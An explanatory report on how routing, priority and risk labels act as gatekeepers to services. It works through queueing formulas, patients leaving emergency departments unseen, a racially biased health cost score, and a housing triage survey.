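# Low-stakes classifiers that become gatekeepers to services, callbacks and offers

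## When does a sorting tool become a gatekeeper?

A classifier is a rule or model that assigns each case a category or a score. Organisations use classifiers to sort people such as callers to a benefits office, would-be tenants, job applicants and customers with a complaint. Some of these classifiers are gatekeepers, meaning that in practice they determine who gets served, who gets a call back, or who is offered a home or a job, even if nobody in the organisation calls this a decision. The categories often have modest names, such as "priority", "qualified lead" or "route to self-service", and the people who choose the names tend to think of them as administrative details.

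Many classifiers work in two stages. A formula turns what the organisation knows about a case into a score, and one or more thresholds then divide the scores into categories. In Massachusetts schools, for example, every student got a score on the state mathematics test, and the state set three cut-points that divided the scores into four labels, from "Failing" to "Advanced". Two students a point apart could be equally good at mathematics and still get different labels.

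Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, asked whether performance labels mattered when they carried no official consequences for the student. They studied low-income students in urban schools whose tenth-grade scores lay close to the top cut-point. Being labelled "Advanced" instead of "Proficient" raised the probability of going to college by five percentage points, and by ten among students who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. The label held no information beyond the score, yet students, or their parents and teachers, seem to have acted on it. The study could not identify whose reaction produced the effect. The researchers had titled an earlier paper *The High-Stakes Effects of “Low-Stakes” Testing* (2009). The effect does not appear everywhere. In Colorado, students who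 learned from a college entrance test that they were "college-ready" in a subject were no more likely to enrol than students who did not.

### Routing, prioritisation and qualification

Sorting tools do three jobs that are easy to confuse. Routing sends a case to a channel, such as the billing team, the Spanish line or a chatbot. Prioritisation sets the order in which staff take cases. Qualification decides which cases go forward at all, as when a sales team calls only the leads that score above a threshold. Routing and prioritisation can also exclude cases, though only qualification sounds like a decision. Sending some callers to a slower line lowers their priority, and when more cases arrive than staff can handle, those with a low enough priority are never handled.

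An operational label is an output that its makers or users describe as an aid to workflow (routing, priority, qualification) and not as a decision about a person. "Record(s) Found", on a tenant-screening report, is one. To find out what such a label does, one needs a second quantity, the label effect: the change in one person's chance of getting the service, callback or offer if only the label changed. For a label "priority" and its alternative "standard", it is

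label effect = P(service, if "priority") − P(service, if "standard")

with everything else about the person and the office held the same. Gatekeeping is therefore a matter of degree. A label that moves someone's chance from 90% to 10% is a gatekeeper by any reasonable standard, and one that moves it from 90% to 89% is not.

### Why the raw gap misleads

Comparing how people with different labels fared usually gives the wrong estimate of a label's effect, because those people also differ in other ways.

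Take an invented legal-advice charity. Each week its software marks 100 requests "priority" and 100 "standard". Staff find it easier to book people who have their papers ready, whatever the label, so the chance of an appointment depends on both:

| | Papers ready | Papers missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Priority" | 90% | 40% |
| "Standard" | 70% | 20% |

The label effect is 20 points for everybody. Suppose the software is more likely to label a request priority when the papers are ready, so that 80 of the 100 priority requests have their papers ready and only 20 of the 100 standard requests do. Then 80 priority requests lead to an appointment (72 with papers, 8 without), compared with 30 standard requests (14 with papers, 16 without). The raw gap is 50 points, two and a half times the label effect.

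Suppose instead that the charity retunes the software to favour people in a crisis, who mostly arrive without papers, and the two groups' shares of people with papers swap. Then 50 priority requests succeed (18 with papers and 32 without), against 60 standard ones (56 with and 4 without). The raw gap is minus 10 points. An auditor with only these totals would conclude that "priority" hurts people, even though it still raises each person's chance by 20 points. Having papers raises a person's chance by 50 points, and the shares with papers differ by 60 percentage points between the groups. This difference therefore adds 30 points to the raw gap in the first version and subtracts 30 in the second.

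Something close to the second version happened in Wisconsin. Since 2012 the state has scored children in grades 5 to 8 on their likelihood of finishing high school on time, and used thresholds to sort them into risk categories. Schools got a list with a colour beside each name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high (The Markup, *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied nearly a decade of these labels. About 97% of "low-risk" students graduated on time, compared with 70% of "high-risk" students, a gap of 27 points. The researchers also compared students just either side of a threshold, who were alike in nearly everything except the label. Being placed in the higher-risk category appeared to *raise*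 on-time graduation by about five points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect, but it could not plausibly have caused the 27-point gap.

A raw gap can also understate what a label does. If a "high-risk" label brings help, the gap shrinks as that help becomes more effective. When the person does well because of the help, the prediction looks mistaken afterwards, a problem that *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) treats formally.

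Researchers have ways round this, but each has limits. They can adjust for the other differences they have measured. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) did so for students who made slow early progress, which is a trait rather than a label. Their dropout rate was 35.4 points above that of other students, and adjustment reduced the difference to about 26. Adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Comparing people just either side of a threshold avoids that problem, but the result holds only for people near it. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) gives this warning about its finding that students who narrowly failed a first course dropped out less than those who narrowly passed. The finding doesn't show that failing badly is good for students.

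### What sets the stakes

A model's accuracy gives little idea of how much hangs on its labels. That depends on four things outside the classifier.

A label has no effect if nobody looks at it, and otherwise its effect depends on what people do with it. Wisconsin recommends, but does not require, that schools look at "high-risk" students first, and about two-thirds of districts use the system regularly. The same high-risk label could lead to tutoring in one school and lowered expectations in another.

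**How scarce the service is** affects whether a sorting tool becomes a gatekeeper. If the charity above hires enough advisers to see everyone within the week, its "standard" label delays people by a few days at most. That may still be too long for someone with a court date on Thursday, so scarcity has to include how long people wait. It also matters whether they can get the same service elsewhere.

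Whether a sorting tool becomes a gatekeeper depends partly on whether the person can try again. A caller who gets cut off can ring back, but an applicant cannot reapply for a flat that somebody else has moved into. Philosophers and computer scientists use *recourse* to mean advice about what a person could change to get a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that such advice presupposes that the person accepts the decision as unproblematic. It also presupposes that she knows a decision was made, and people given operational labels often don't know this.

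**Whether anyone reviews the case.** The same paper distinguishes recourse from contestability, the ability to challenge the decision itself. A challenge requires someone who can review the case afresh and change the result. If staff review only the top of a list, the review doesn't protect people at the bottom. Even staff who look at every case may follow the machine's output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

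An organisation can change any of these without altering the model, so a model that was harmless when its buyers tested it can become a gatekeeper after a hiring freeze.

### Three hard cases

Spam filters aren't bought to choose staff, but they have blocked résumés because "cum laude" contains a listed obscenity. The applicant hears nothing, which is common when applying for jobs, so she doesn't write again. The employer doesn't know there was a case to review. For that applicant, the label effect is nearly as large as whatever chance she had, so the filter is a gatekeeper by the definition, even though most of what it catches is junk. This seems right, provided "gatekeeper" describes a classifier at a particular point in a process rather than the product, since the same filter stops being a gatekeeper if a recruiter reads the junk folder every evening.

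Callers to Florida's helpline for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pressed 1 for English, 2 for Spanish or 3 for Creole. This call router is a low-stakes classifier, and callers apply the label themselves. Between September 2024 and February 2025, two staff members of UnidosUS, a Hispanic civil rights organisation, made 348 calls at matched times, with identical choices after the language prompt. UnidosUS's *One Year Later* (2025) reports an average wait of 13 minutes in English and 54 in Spanish. The line cut off 5% of the English calls and 45% of the Spanish ones. Statewide averages cannot show a difference like this, as Georgetown CCF's *Call Center Data Shows Trends Across States* (2024) noted about an earlier round of calls.

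The menu alone does not explain the gap in wait times, because in January 2024 English callers waited longer, at 66 minutes on average compared with 47 for Spanish callers. The balance of staff and demand for each language is a likelier explanation. According to Florida Politics' *DCF call center wait time nears an hour for Spanish speakers*, UnidosUS wants the state to hire more bilingual staff, which would leave the menu unchanged.

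Whether the router is a gatekeeper depends on the caller. A bilingual caller can press 1 to undo the label. Someone with little English can also reach a person sooner by pressing 1, but perhaps not one who can help. UnidosUS counts 480,000 Latinos with limited English on Florida's Medicaid rolls. During a period when 832,000 Floridians lost coverage for procedural reasons, the phone was the only way for many residents to complete the paperwork. The testers hung up as soon as a human answered, so they measured only access to a person. How many people lost insurance because of the Spanish queue remains unknown.

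A bank that openly refuses a loan is plainly a gatekeeper, and the label "refused" has a very large effect. But it is not an operational label, because nobody describes a refusal as workflow, so this case marks the limit of the report's subject. The applicant knows what happened and can complain or go to another lender. If the bank's software instead marks an application "hold for documents" and no one ever asks for the documents, the applicant also gets no loan but has much less information to act on.

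### Disparate impact and alignment

The label effect concerns individuals, while disparate impact arises when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. In housing law, Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, describes it as liability for neutral practices that have discriminatory effects, with no need to prove that the landlord meant any harm. A label can ruin individual people's chances without having a disparate impact if it falls evenly on every group. A label with a small effect on each person can still have a disparate impact if it falls almost entirely on one group.

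US federal regulators are moving away from disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the 1974 law against credit discrimination. Bloomberg Government (2026) reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* that lenders would then face discrimination claims only where there is evidence of intent, and that critics objected that the change comes just as lenders rely more on AI. The housing department proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact regulations. Claims under the Fair Housing Act and several states' laws survive the credit rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) in *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. By contrast, Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* describes state rules that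 cover employment, housing and lending.

Engineers have a broader notion, the alignment evaluation, in which testers check whether an AI system behaves as its developers and the people it affects would want, not only whether it is accurate. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it can mislead. Wisconsin's scores sorted students well and were more accurate for non-White students than for White ones, yet Perdomo and colleagues found that the differences could put White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White students for help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) therefore calls on designers to map how predictions inform decisions and outcomes before they choose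 what to predict.

### The case for sorting

People who run busy services have a good answer to much of the criticism of sorting tools. They cannot see everyone at once, so they have to sort somehow. An office that switches off its software will still sort people, most likely by order of arrival. Treating every queue label as a serious decision would also take staff away from the people waiting.

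Order of arrival is not a neutral baseline either. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) compares eight ways of allocating resources such as organs and vaccines, and rejects first-come, first-served because it favours the well-off, who hear about a service sooner, travel faster, and can wait in line without losing wages or having to arrange childcare. Persad and colleagues preferred a lottery as one part of a system, since it is hard to corrupt and needs little information, though it ignores everything that might matter about a case. Others have seen more merit in queues. In 1962 a committee in Seattle chose patients for scarce dialysis machines partly by "social worth" and ended up favouring the popular and the devout. The University of Washington's *Resource Allocation* reports that many bioethicists thought a lottery or a plain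 queue would have been fairer.

The argument correctly implies that the fair comparison for a sorting tool is with whatever would replace it, and some tools will be better than their replacements. But it does not justify describing the sorting as mere workflow. Even in organ transplantation, where everyone involved knows that someone is choosing, Persad and colleagues complain that many allocation systems neither state their principles nor justify them.

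## How does a low place in a queue become a refusal?

An office that marks a request "low priority" is promising to deal with it later. How much later depends on how busy the office is, and the wait grows more steeply with workload than most people expect. In an invented example, a help desk has one clerk, and software labels each new ticket "high" or "low". The clerk takes the oldest high ticket first, starts a low one only when no high ticket is waiting, and finishes each ticket even if a more urgent one arrives. Queueing theorists call this non-preemptive priority and have known how to calculate its average waits since the 1950s.

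### The waiting-time formulas

In the usual model, tickets arrive at random and independently of one another (a Poisson process), so they sometimes come in bunches. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most tickets are quick and a few take very long. Under this distribution, the expected time left on a ticket is the same however long the clerk has already spent on it.

The formulas use these symbols:

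- s is the service rate, the number of tickets the clerk can handle in an hour. An average ticket takes 1/s hours.
- r1 and r2 are the loads of the high and low classes. A class's load is its arrivals per hour divided by s, which is the share of the clerk's time that the class needs.
- W0 is the average time a new ticket waits for the clerk to finish the one in hand. The clerk is busy a fraction r1 + r2 of the time, and a ticket in hand has on average 1/s hours to go, so W0 = (r1 + r2)/s.
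- W1 and W2 are the average waits of high and low tickets before the clerk starts on them.

Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives both waits in a few lines. A high ticket waits for the ticket in hand and then for the high tickets ahead of it. By Little's law, the average number of tickets in a queue equals their arrival rate times their average wait, so clearing the high tickets ahead takes r1 × W1 hours. Therefore

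W1 = W0 + r1·W1, which gives W1 = W0/(1 − r1).

A low ticket has more to wait for. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) lists the parts: the ticket in hand, the high tickets already in the queue, the low tickets ahead, and all the high tickets that arrive in the meantime and go in front. In symbols,

W2 = W0 + r1·W1 + r2·W2 + r1·W2.

The first two terms add up to W1, so

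W2 = W1/(1 − r1 − r2) = W0/((1 − r1)(1 − r1 − r2)).

The term 1 − r1 − r2 is the share of the day the clerk is idle. A low-priority ticket's average wait is a high-priority ticket's average wait divided by that share, so it grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

Cobham published the general formulas in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), using the example of urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel. Kesten and Runnenburg derived the averages again by another method in *Priority in Waiting Line Problems* (1957), and said they had not understood Cobham's proof.

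### One classifier under three loads

Suppose the clerk can handle ten tickets an hour, and four high and five low tickets arrive each hour. Then r1 is 0.4, r2 is 0.5 and W0 is 0.09 hours, or 5.4 minutes. High tickets wait 5.4/0.6 = 9 minutes on average, and low tickets wait 9/0.1 = 90 minutes. If the clerk took tickets in order of arrival, everyone would wait 54 minutes on average. The table shows what happens when only the number of low tickets increases.

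| Low tickets per hour | Share of capacity needed | Average wait, high | Average wait, low | Average wait without priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 9 minutes | 90 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 5.8 | 98% | 10 minutes | 490 minutes | 294 minutes |
| 7 | 110% | 10 minutes | no limit | no limit |

Between the first row and the second, total demand rises by 9% and the average wait for low-priority tickets more than quintuples. These are long-run averages, and a real desk would need many weeks of unbroken demand at that level to reach 490 minutes. A small increase in capacity can also cut the wait sharply. If the clerk could handle eleven tickets an hour instead of ten, the low-priority wait in the first row would fall from 90 minutes to 39.

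In the third row, demand exceeds capacity. High tickets still wait only about ten minutes on average. The clerk can handle ten tickets an hour, and four of those are high, which leaves time for six of the seven low tickets that arrive. The pile of unanswered low tickets therefore grows by one an hour. If the clerk takes low tickets oldest first and nobody withdraws one, each will get an answer eventually, but the wait keeps lengthening. After a 40-hour week, a new low ticket has about 40 ahead of it and waits nearly seven working hours. After half a year, it waits more than four weeks. Kesten and Runnenburg state that, for any number of classes, waits in the upper classes stabilize under overload while waits in the lower classes grow without limit.

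The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. But a ticket that the software wrongly marks "low" is delayed by 81 minutes in the first row and eight hours in the second, and in the third it may never get an answer. The people running the desk could easily miss this if they watch only the urgent queue, where the wait rises from nine minutes to ten.

### Who pays for priority

Priority doesn't shorten the average wait at this desk. In the first row, four tickets wait 9 minutes and five wait 90, which averages 54, the same as without priority. Virtamo gives the general result as Kleinrock's conservation theorem. As long as the clerk never idles while tickets are waiting, the order of work doesn't affect how much work is waiting. If high and low tickets also take equally long on average, the order doesn't affect the average number of people waiting or their average wait, so any time one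 class saves in total is added to the other's waits.

The theorem allows an exception when the labels are related to job length. Virtamo's example is the queue at a copying machine, where people usually let someone with a single page go ahead of someone copying a whole report. Putting short jobs first reduces the average delay. In *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021), a queue at 90% load had an average delay of 10 times the length of a typical job when served in order of arrival, and 4.6 times with a fast class for short jobs. But the delay for customers outside the fast class rose from 12 to 29, and at 95% load it rose from 23 to 89.

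So the case for priority at the help desk has to be that a minute of waiting harms some people more than others, not that priority is efficient. In each hour of the first example, priority saves the four high tickets 45 minutes each and adds 36 minutes to each of the five low ones, which moves 180 minutes of waiting from one group to the other. If a minute does three times as much harm to a person with a high ticket, this is a good trade. If the software labelled tickets at random, the move would achieve nothing. An emergency department that treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle easily meets the condition, but a company that serves its most profitable customers first needs a different defence.

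The argument for priority is strongest when the queue is overloaded, because without priority the urgent cases would also be stuck in a line that never stops growing, but overload is also when the low label does the most damage. The calculation also counts every minute of waiting as equally harmful, however long a person has already waited, which is wrong if she loses everything at some point by leaving or missing a deadline.

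### People give up

The formulas assume that everybody stays until the clerk reaches them, but in practice people leave. Emergency departments are the best place to study this because hospitals keep records of these departures, usually called "left without being seen".

Comparing busy days with quiet ones makes it hard to isolate the effect of a longer wait, because busy days differ in other ways. The way Niagara Health in Ontario rounds its predicted waits happens to offer a better comparison. Niagara Health runs three emergency departments and two smaller urgent care centres, and posts predicted waits online and in its waiting rooms. An algorithm makes a new prediction every six minutes, to the minute or finer, but patients see only a multiple of 30 minutes, and not always the nearest one. A prediction of 56 minutes appears as 30, and one of 57 appears as 60. Strobel (2024), in *Who responds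 to longer wait times?*, compared sites whose predictions fell within three minutes either side of such a jump. Their predicted waits were nearly the same, but patients at one saw a figure half an hour longer.

The extra half-hour on the screen led to 15% fewer people waiting at the urgent care centres and 2% fewer at the emergency departments within three hours. *Waiting for Dr. Godot* (2023), an earlier version of the study, breaks this down by triage level, the score from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that each patient gets on arrival. The number of patients waiting in levels 1 and 2 did not change significantly. After 90 minutes, the number waiting at the urgent care centres had fallen by 7.5% in level 3, 20% in level 4 and 25% in level 5.

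Strobel counted people in waiting rooms, so the figures combine those who walked out with those who never came, and some of them may have gone to a family doctor instead. Still, the posted number alone made the difference. Strobel suggests that posting waits could relieve crowding, since it mostly puts off the people who need care least. The results weaken this argument where waits are longest. At a posted wait of four hours, a 10% longer wait was associated with roughly 5% fewer patients in the less urgent levels and 20% fewer in levels 1 and 2. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that a long enough wait also turns away very sick people.

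Ordinary hospital records also show less urgent patients leaving more often, with an exception. Batt and Terwiesch (2013), in *Waiting Patiently*, analysed walk-in visits to a large American teaching hospital that did not usually tell patients their triage level. Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen*, examined 170,536 visits to the Ottawa Hospital and found that patients left unseen in 9.1% of them.

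| Triage level | American hospital: average wait | American hospital: left unseen | Ottawa: left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 hours | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 1.9 hours | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 1.3 hours | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 1.3 hours | 7.4% | 13.5% |

In Ottawa, the share of patients who leave rises steadily as urgency falls. After adjustment for age, sex, time of arrival, complaint and crowding, the odds of leaving were 2.8 times as high at level 5 as at level 2. People with minor problems have less reason to stay whatever level a nurse assigns, so this isn't an effect of the label. In the American hospital, patients in the middle levels waited longest and were the most likely to leave. Most patients in levels 4 and 5 went to a "FastTrack" with its own seven beds and usually its own nurse practitioners, so they weren't competing with sicker patients for rooms. A low label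 did less harm there because the hospital had set aside capacity for the patients who got one.

Seeing others get priority also seems to drive people away. According to the abstract of the published version of *Waiting Patiently*, one more person in the waiting room raised the chance of leaving by the same amount as 25 more minutes of waiting, and one more arrival by the same amount as 5 more minutes. Patients were also sensitive to seeing later arrivals go in ahead of them. Callers can't see any of this, so the figures may not apply to call centres.

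More people leave when load rises, as the help-desk example would suggest. *Missing the boat* (Fayyaz, Khursheed and colleagues, 2013) found that 19.8% of patients at an emergency department in Karachi left unseen when it was on diversion, which normally means it is too full to accept more ambulances, against 9.8% at other times. Load can also rise without extra demand if the work slows down. *Emergency Department Overcrowding Despite Lower Post-Pandemic Volumes*, a study of four Italian hospitals, found that visits were about 5% lower in 2024 than in 2019, but 17% more people left unseen. Admitted patients typically spent over 19 hours in the department, up from about 13.

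The share of emergency room visits that end with the patient leaving untreated varies widely. Healio's *Many who leave emergency rooms without been seen return within a week* (2025) reports a study of more than 1,500 American hospitals in which the share was 1.1%. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Too many Canadians are leaving emergency rooms untreated* puts the Canadian share for 2024 at 7.8%, or 1.27 million visits.

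Whether leaving an emergency department unseen amounts to a refusal depends on what happens next. Older Canadian research linked long waits to more deaths and hospital admissions but found no added risk from leaving itself, which fits the idea that those who leave are well enough to do so. *Turbulence in the system* (McNaughton, Austin and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that this still holds in Ontario. The average monthly share of adult visits in which the patient left unseen rose from 3.1% before the pandemic to 4.9% in the year to March 2023. Among those who left, the share who died or entered hospital within a week rose from 2.9% to 3.4%. The study doesn't compare people who left with people who stayed, and the later group included more patients whom nurses had triaged as emergencies, so it can't establish that leaving caused the harm. But it does suggest that the people who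 leave are no longer only those with little wrong with them. About a fifth were back in an emergency department within a week and almost two-fifths saw a doctor elsewhere, so for many of them leaving meant a delay.

People who give up also make an overloaded office look less overloaded than it is. At the help desk with seven low-priority tickets an hour, the backlog stops growing once one person an hour gives up. If the desk then averages waits over only the tickets it answered, its reported average will look tolerable but leave out the people who gave up.

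### Time runs out

A low place in a queue amounts to a refusal when the answer comes too late to be useful, even if the person waits to the end. This can happen to a tenant who needs advice before a hearing, or to anyone whose form has a closing date.

Deadlines make the effect of load even sharper. For the help desk without priority classes, the chance that a ticket waits longer than t hours is

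P(wait > t) = r·e^(−(s − a)t),

where a is the number of tickets arriving per hour, r is a/s, and e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the answer is worthless after four hours. With nine arrivals an hour, 1.6% of tickets miss the deadline. With 9.8 it's 44%. Priority shelters the high tickets from this and leaves the low ones with more than their share of the misses.

Some deadlines are set by the office. In the hospital that Batt and Terwiesch studied, staff called a patient's name up to three times. If nobody answered the third call, they recorded the patient as having left without being seen and closed the file, on average more than four hours after arrival. This is reasonable, since an absent patient shouldn't hold up a bed. But the file then records the departure as the patient's choice, however much the wait contributed to it. The times in such files are also unreliable. In *Beyond Wait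 Times*, O'Leary, Adams and colleagues (2026) found a median of about five hours between triage and recorded departure for patients who left a hospital in New Brunswick, but they warn that the true figure may be lower because staff may not have noticed an absence right away.

### Staff stop partway down the list

In many offices, software ranks all the open cases by score, and staff work down from the top until the day ends. The capacity cutoff is the point in the ranking where staff, places or time run out, so nobody below it is reached.

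If a council team has 200 requests for a home visit and five visitors who can each make ten visits a day, the person ranked 50th gets a visit and the person ranked 51st doesn't, even if their scores differ only in the third decimal place. Nobody chose that cutoff, and if one visitor is ill, it moves up to 40 and ten people lose their visits with no change in their scores. If 30 people with higher scores apply overnight, the person who was 45th drops to 75th. An auditor who reads the software will find a ranking but no threshold, because the staff rota sets the threshold.

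The label effect is very uneven in such a system. Moving one person up ten places would get them a visit if they ranked 51st to 60th, and would make no difference for the other 190 people. The effect averages five percentage points over all 200 people, but for those ten it determines whether they get a visit. If one group's scores cluster just below the cutoff, a small difference in scores between groups can also lead to a large difference in who gets a visit.

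Being low on a list can be worse than being low in a queue. At the help desk, a low ticket moves forward whenever the clerk clears one ahead of it. But if the council's software sorts the requests again each morning by score alone, yesterday's 51st person gets no credit for having waited. If the team handles 50 requests a day and 50 new ones with higher scores arrive daily, it never reaches that person. Unlike a hospital, the council may have no category for this outcome, so the request remains "open".

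The usual remedy is to raise a case's priority the longer it waits. Staff at the American hospital did this informally. When no sicker patient needed immediate attention, they might take someone from level 4 who had been there a long time. Such a rule takes some time away from more urgent cases and can't add capacity when the service is overloaded, but it does stop the same people from being passed over every day.

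## What do "risk" and "need" labels in public services measure?

Staff who work down a ranked list until the day ends rely on the ranking to put the right people at the top. In public services, the score behind the ranking usually has a name like "risk", "need" or "vulnerability". No office directly records any of these, so whoever builds the score picks something the office does record, such as last year's medical bills or survey answers. This is the proxy target, the measurable quantity a model predicts in place of what its users care about.

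A proxy for need can mislead even when the model predicts it perfectly. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and full treatment would cost $10,000 a year for each. The first lives near a clinic and gets all of it. The second works shifts, has no car, and gets 70% of it. A perfect forecast of next year's costs would be $10,000 for the first and $7,000 for the second. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a forecast above $8,000, the second patient misses out because she was already getting too little care, and better data for predicting costs would not fix this.

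### A health-risk score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health needs. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks the candidates. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people a year in the United States in 2019.

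*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outsiders, who can only guess how commercial software works, the researchers had the model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and records of the patients' later health and bills.

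The score that the hospital called "risk" was a prediction of the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The model based it on a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. Primary care doctors received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling a patient only if the patient was above the 55th percentile.

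The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The score nearly passed when Y was cost but failed badly when Y was health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score, so the finding doesn't rest only on the diagnoses doctors recorded.

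Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of hospitals, but did not measure how much each contributed.

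The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the disparity raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced the White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly, and it only swaps White patients out and Black patients in. It describes the size of the disparity well, but a hospital shouldn't expect a better model to produce the same change.

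In a second experiment, which is more useful to a hospital choosing software, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the outcome each one predicted.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
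| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the other models' targets reasonably well, so a buyer comparing their accuracy might see little difference. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

One reason to predict cost is that the programmes exist partly to save money. If a hospital switched from the first model to the third, the patients it selected would account for less of its future spending. The whole industry predicted cost too, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it judged them by how well they did so. However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management doesn't reduce total costs, and mostly works by preventing medical crises. If so, avoidable cost would be a better target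 than total cost, even for a hospital that wants to save money. Because the scores were labelled "risk", it was easy to miss that someone had to choose what to predict.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled in the programme, so more than half of the patients above the 97th percentile did not. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each score level and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked within each level. The study counted who qualified and who enrolled, but it did not estimate how much crossing a threshold changed a patient's chance of a place, so it doesn't establish the effect of the label itself.

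After seeing the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried changing only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

On 25 October 2019, the date of the paper, two New York agencies wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sells the software under the name Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but the researchers objected to the software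 predicting cost rather than health need.

The federal government issued a rule for such software in May 2024. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* describes it as prohibiting healthcare providers, among others, from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". A federal court has since struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the health department announced in June 2026 that the core protections remain in force (HHS (2026)). Hospitals may still have to do much of the checking themselves. With federal requirements narrowing, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and to carry out an equity audit before they buy.

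Such an audit needs more than an overall average. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the Obermeyer case using public synthetic data, which imitate the real records without exposing them. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. When they grouped similar patients together, the score underpredicted illness in the sickest groups and overpredicted it in the others, so the errors cancelled out. Black patients were overrepresented in one group, covering a third of the data, where the score was too low for both races, and there was also a gap between Black and White patients within that group. Raising the scores of the sickest patients would correct the underprediction but leave the gap between Black and White patients.

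A small sample can be enough. AEquity, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, identified the less biased target in the same health-cost case from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

### A triage survey that rationed housing

Permanent supportive housing gives people who have been homeless a subsidised home with support services. American communities have far fewer of these homes than people who need one, and most pool their vacancies in a "coordinated entry" system that ranks applicants. For years, many communities ranked people by their scores on the VI-SPDAT, the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions launched it in 2013 as a triage tool to sort people quickly before a proper assessment.

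The survey has about 34 questions on a person's history of homelessness, income, health and use of emergency services. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 17, and about two-thirds of the score comes from health-related questions. In one common scheme, 0 to 3 points meant no housing help, 4 to 8 meant temporary help, and 9 or more meant permanent supportive housing.

The score was labeled "vulnerability", but it was based entirely on what people said about themselves, so it measured the problems they were able and willing to disclose to a particular interviewer on a particular day. A woman who doesn't mention a stay in a psychiatric hospital because she fears losing her children gets a lower score than she would if she mentioned it. Questions about emergency services have the same weakness as medical costs, since someone who needs an ambulance but never calls one looks less vulnerable.

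A survey used this way has to be reliable, meaning that a different interviewer would give the same person about the same score, and valid, meaning that people in greater need get higher scores. Research gives reasons to doubt both. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) reports findings that some answers may vary with who does the interview. On the scheme above, one such answer could move a person from 8 points to 9, and so from temporary help to a permanent home. The Alliance also describes a study in which scores on the youth version predicted who would return to homelessness, and another, on single adults, that found the opposite. Both results are hard to interpret, because if a high score gets someone a lasting home, they don't return to homelessness and the score looks wrong.

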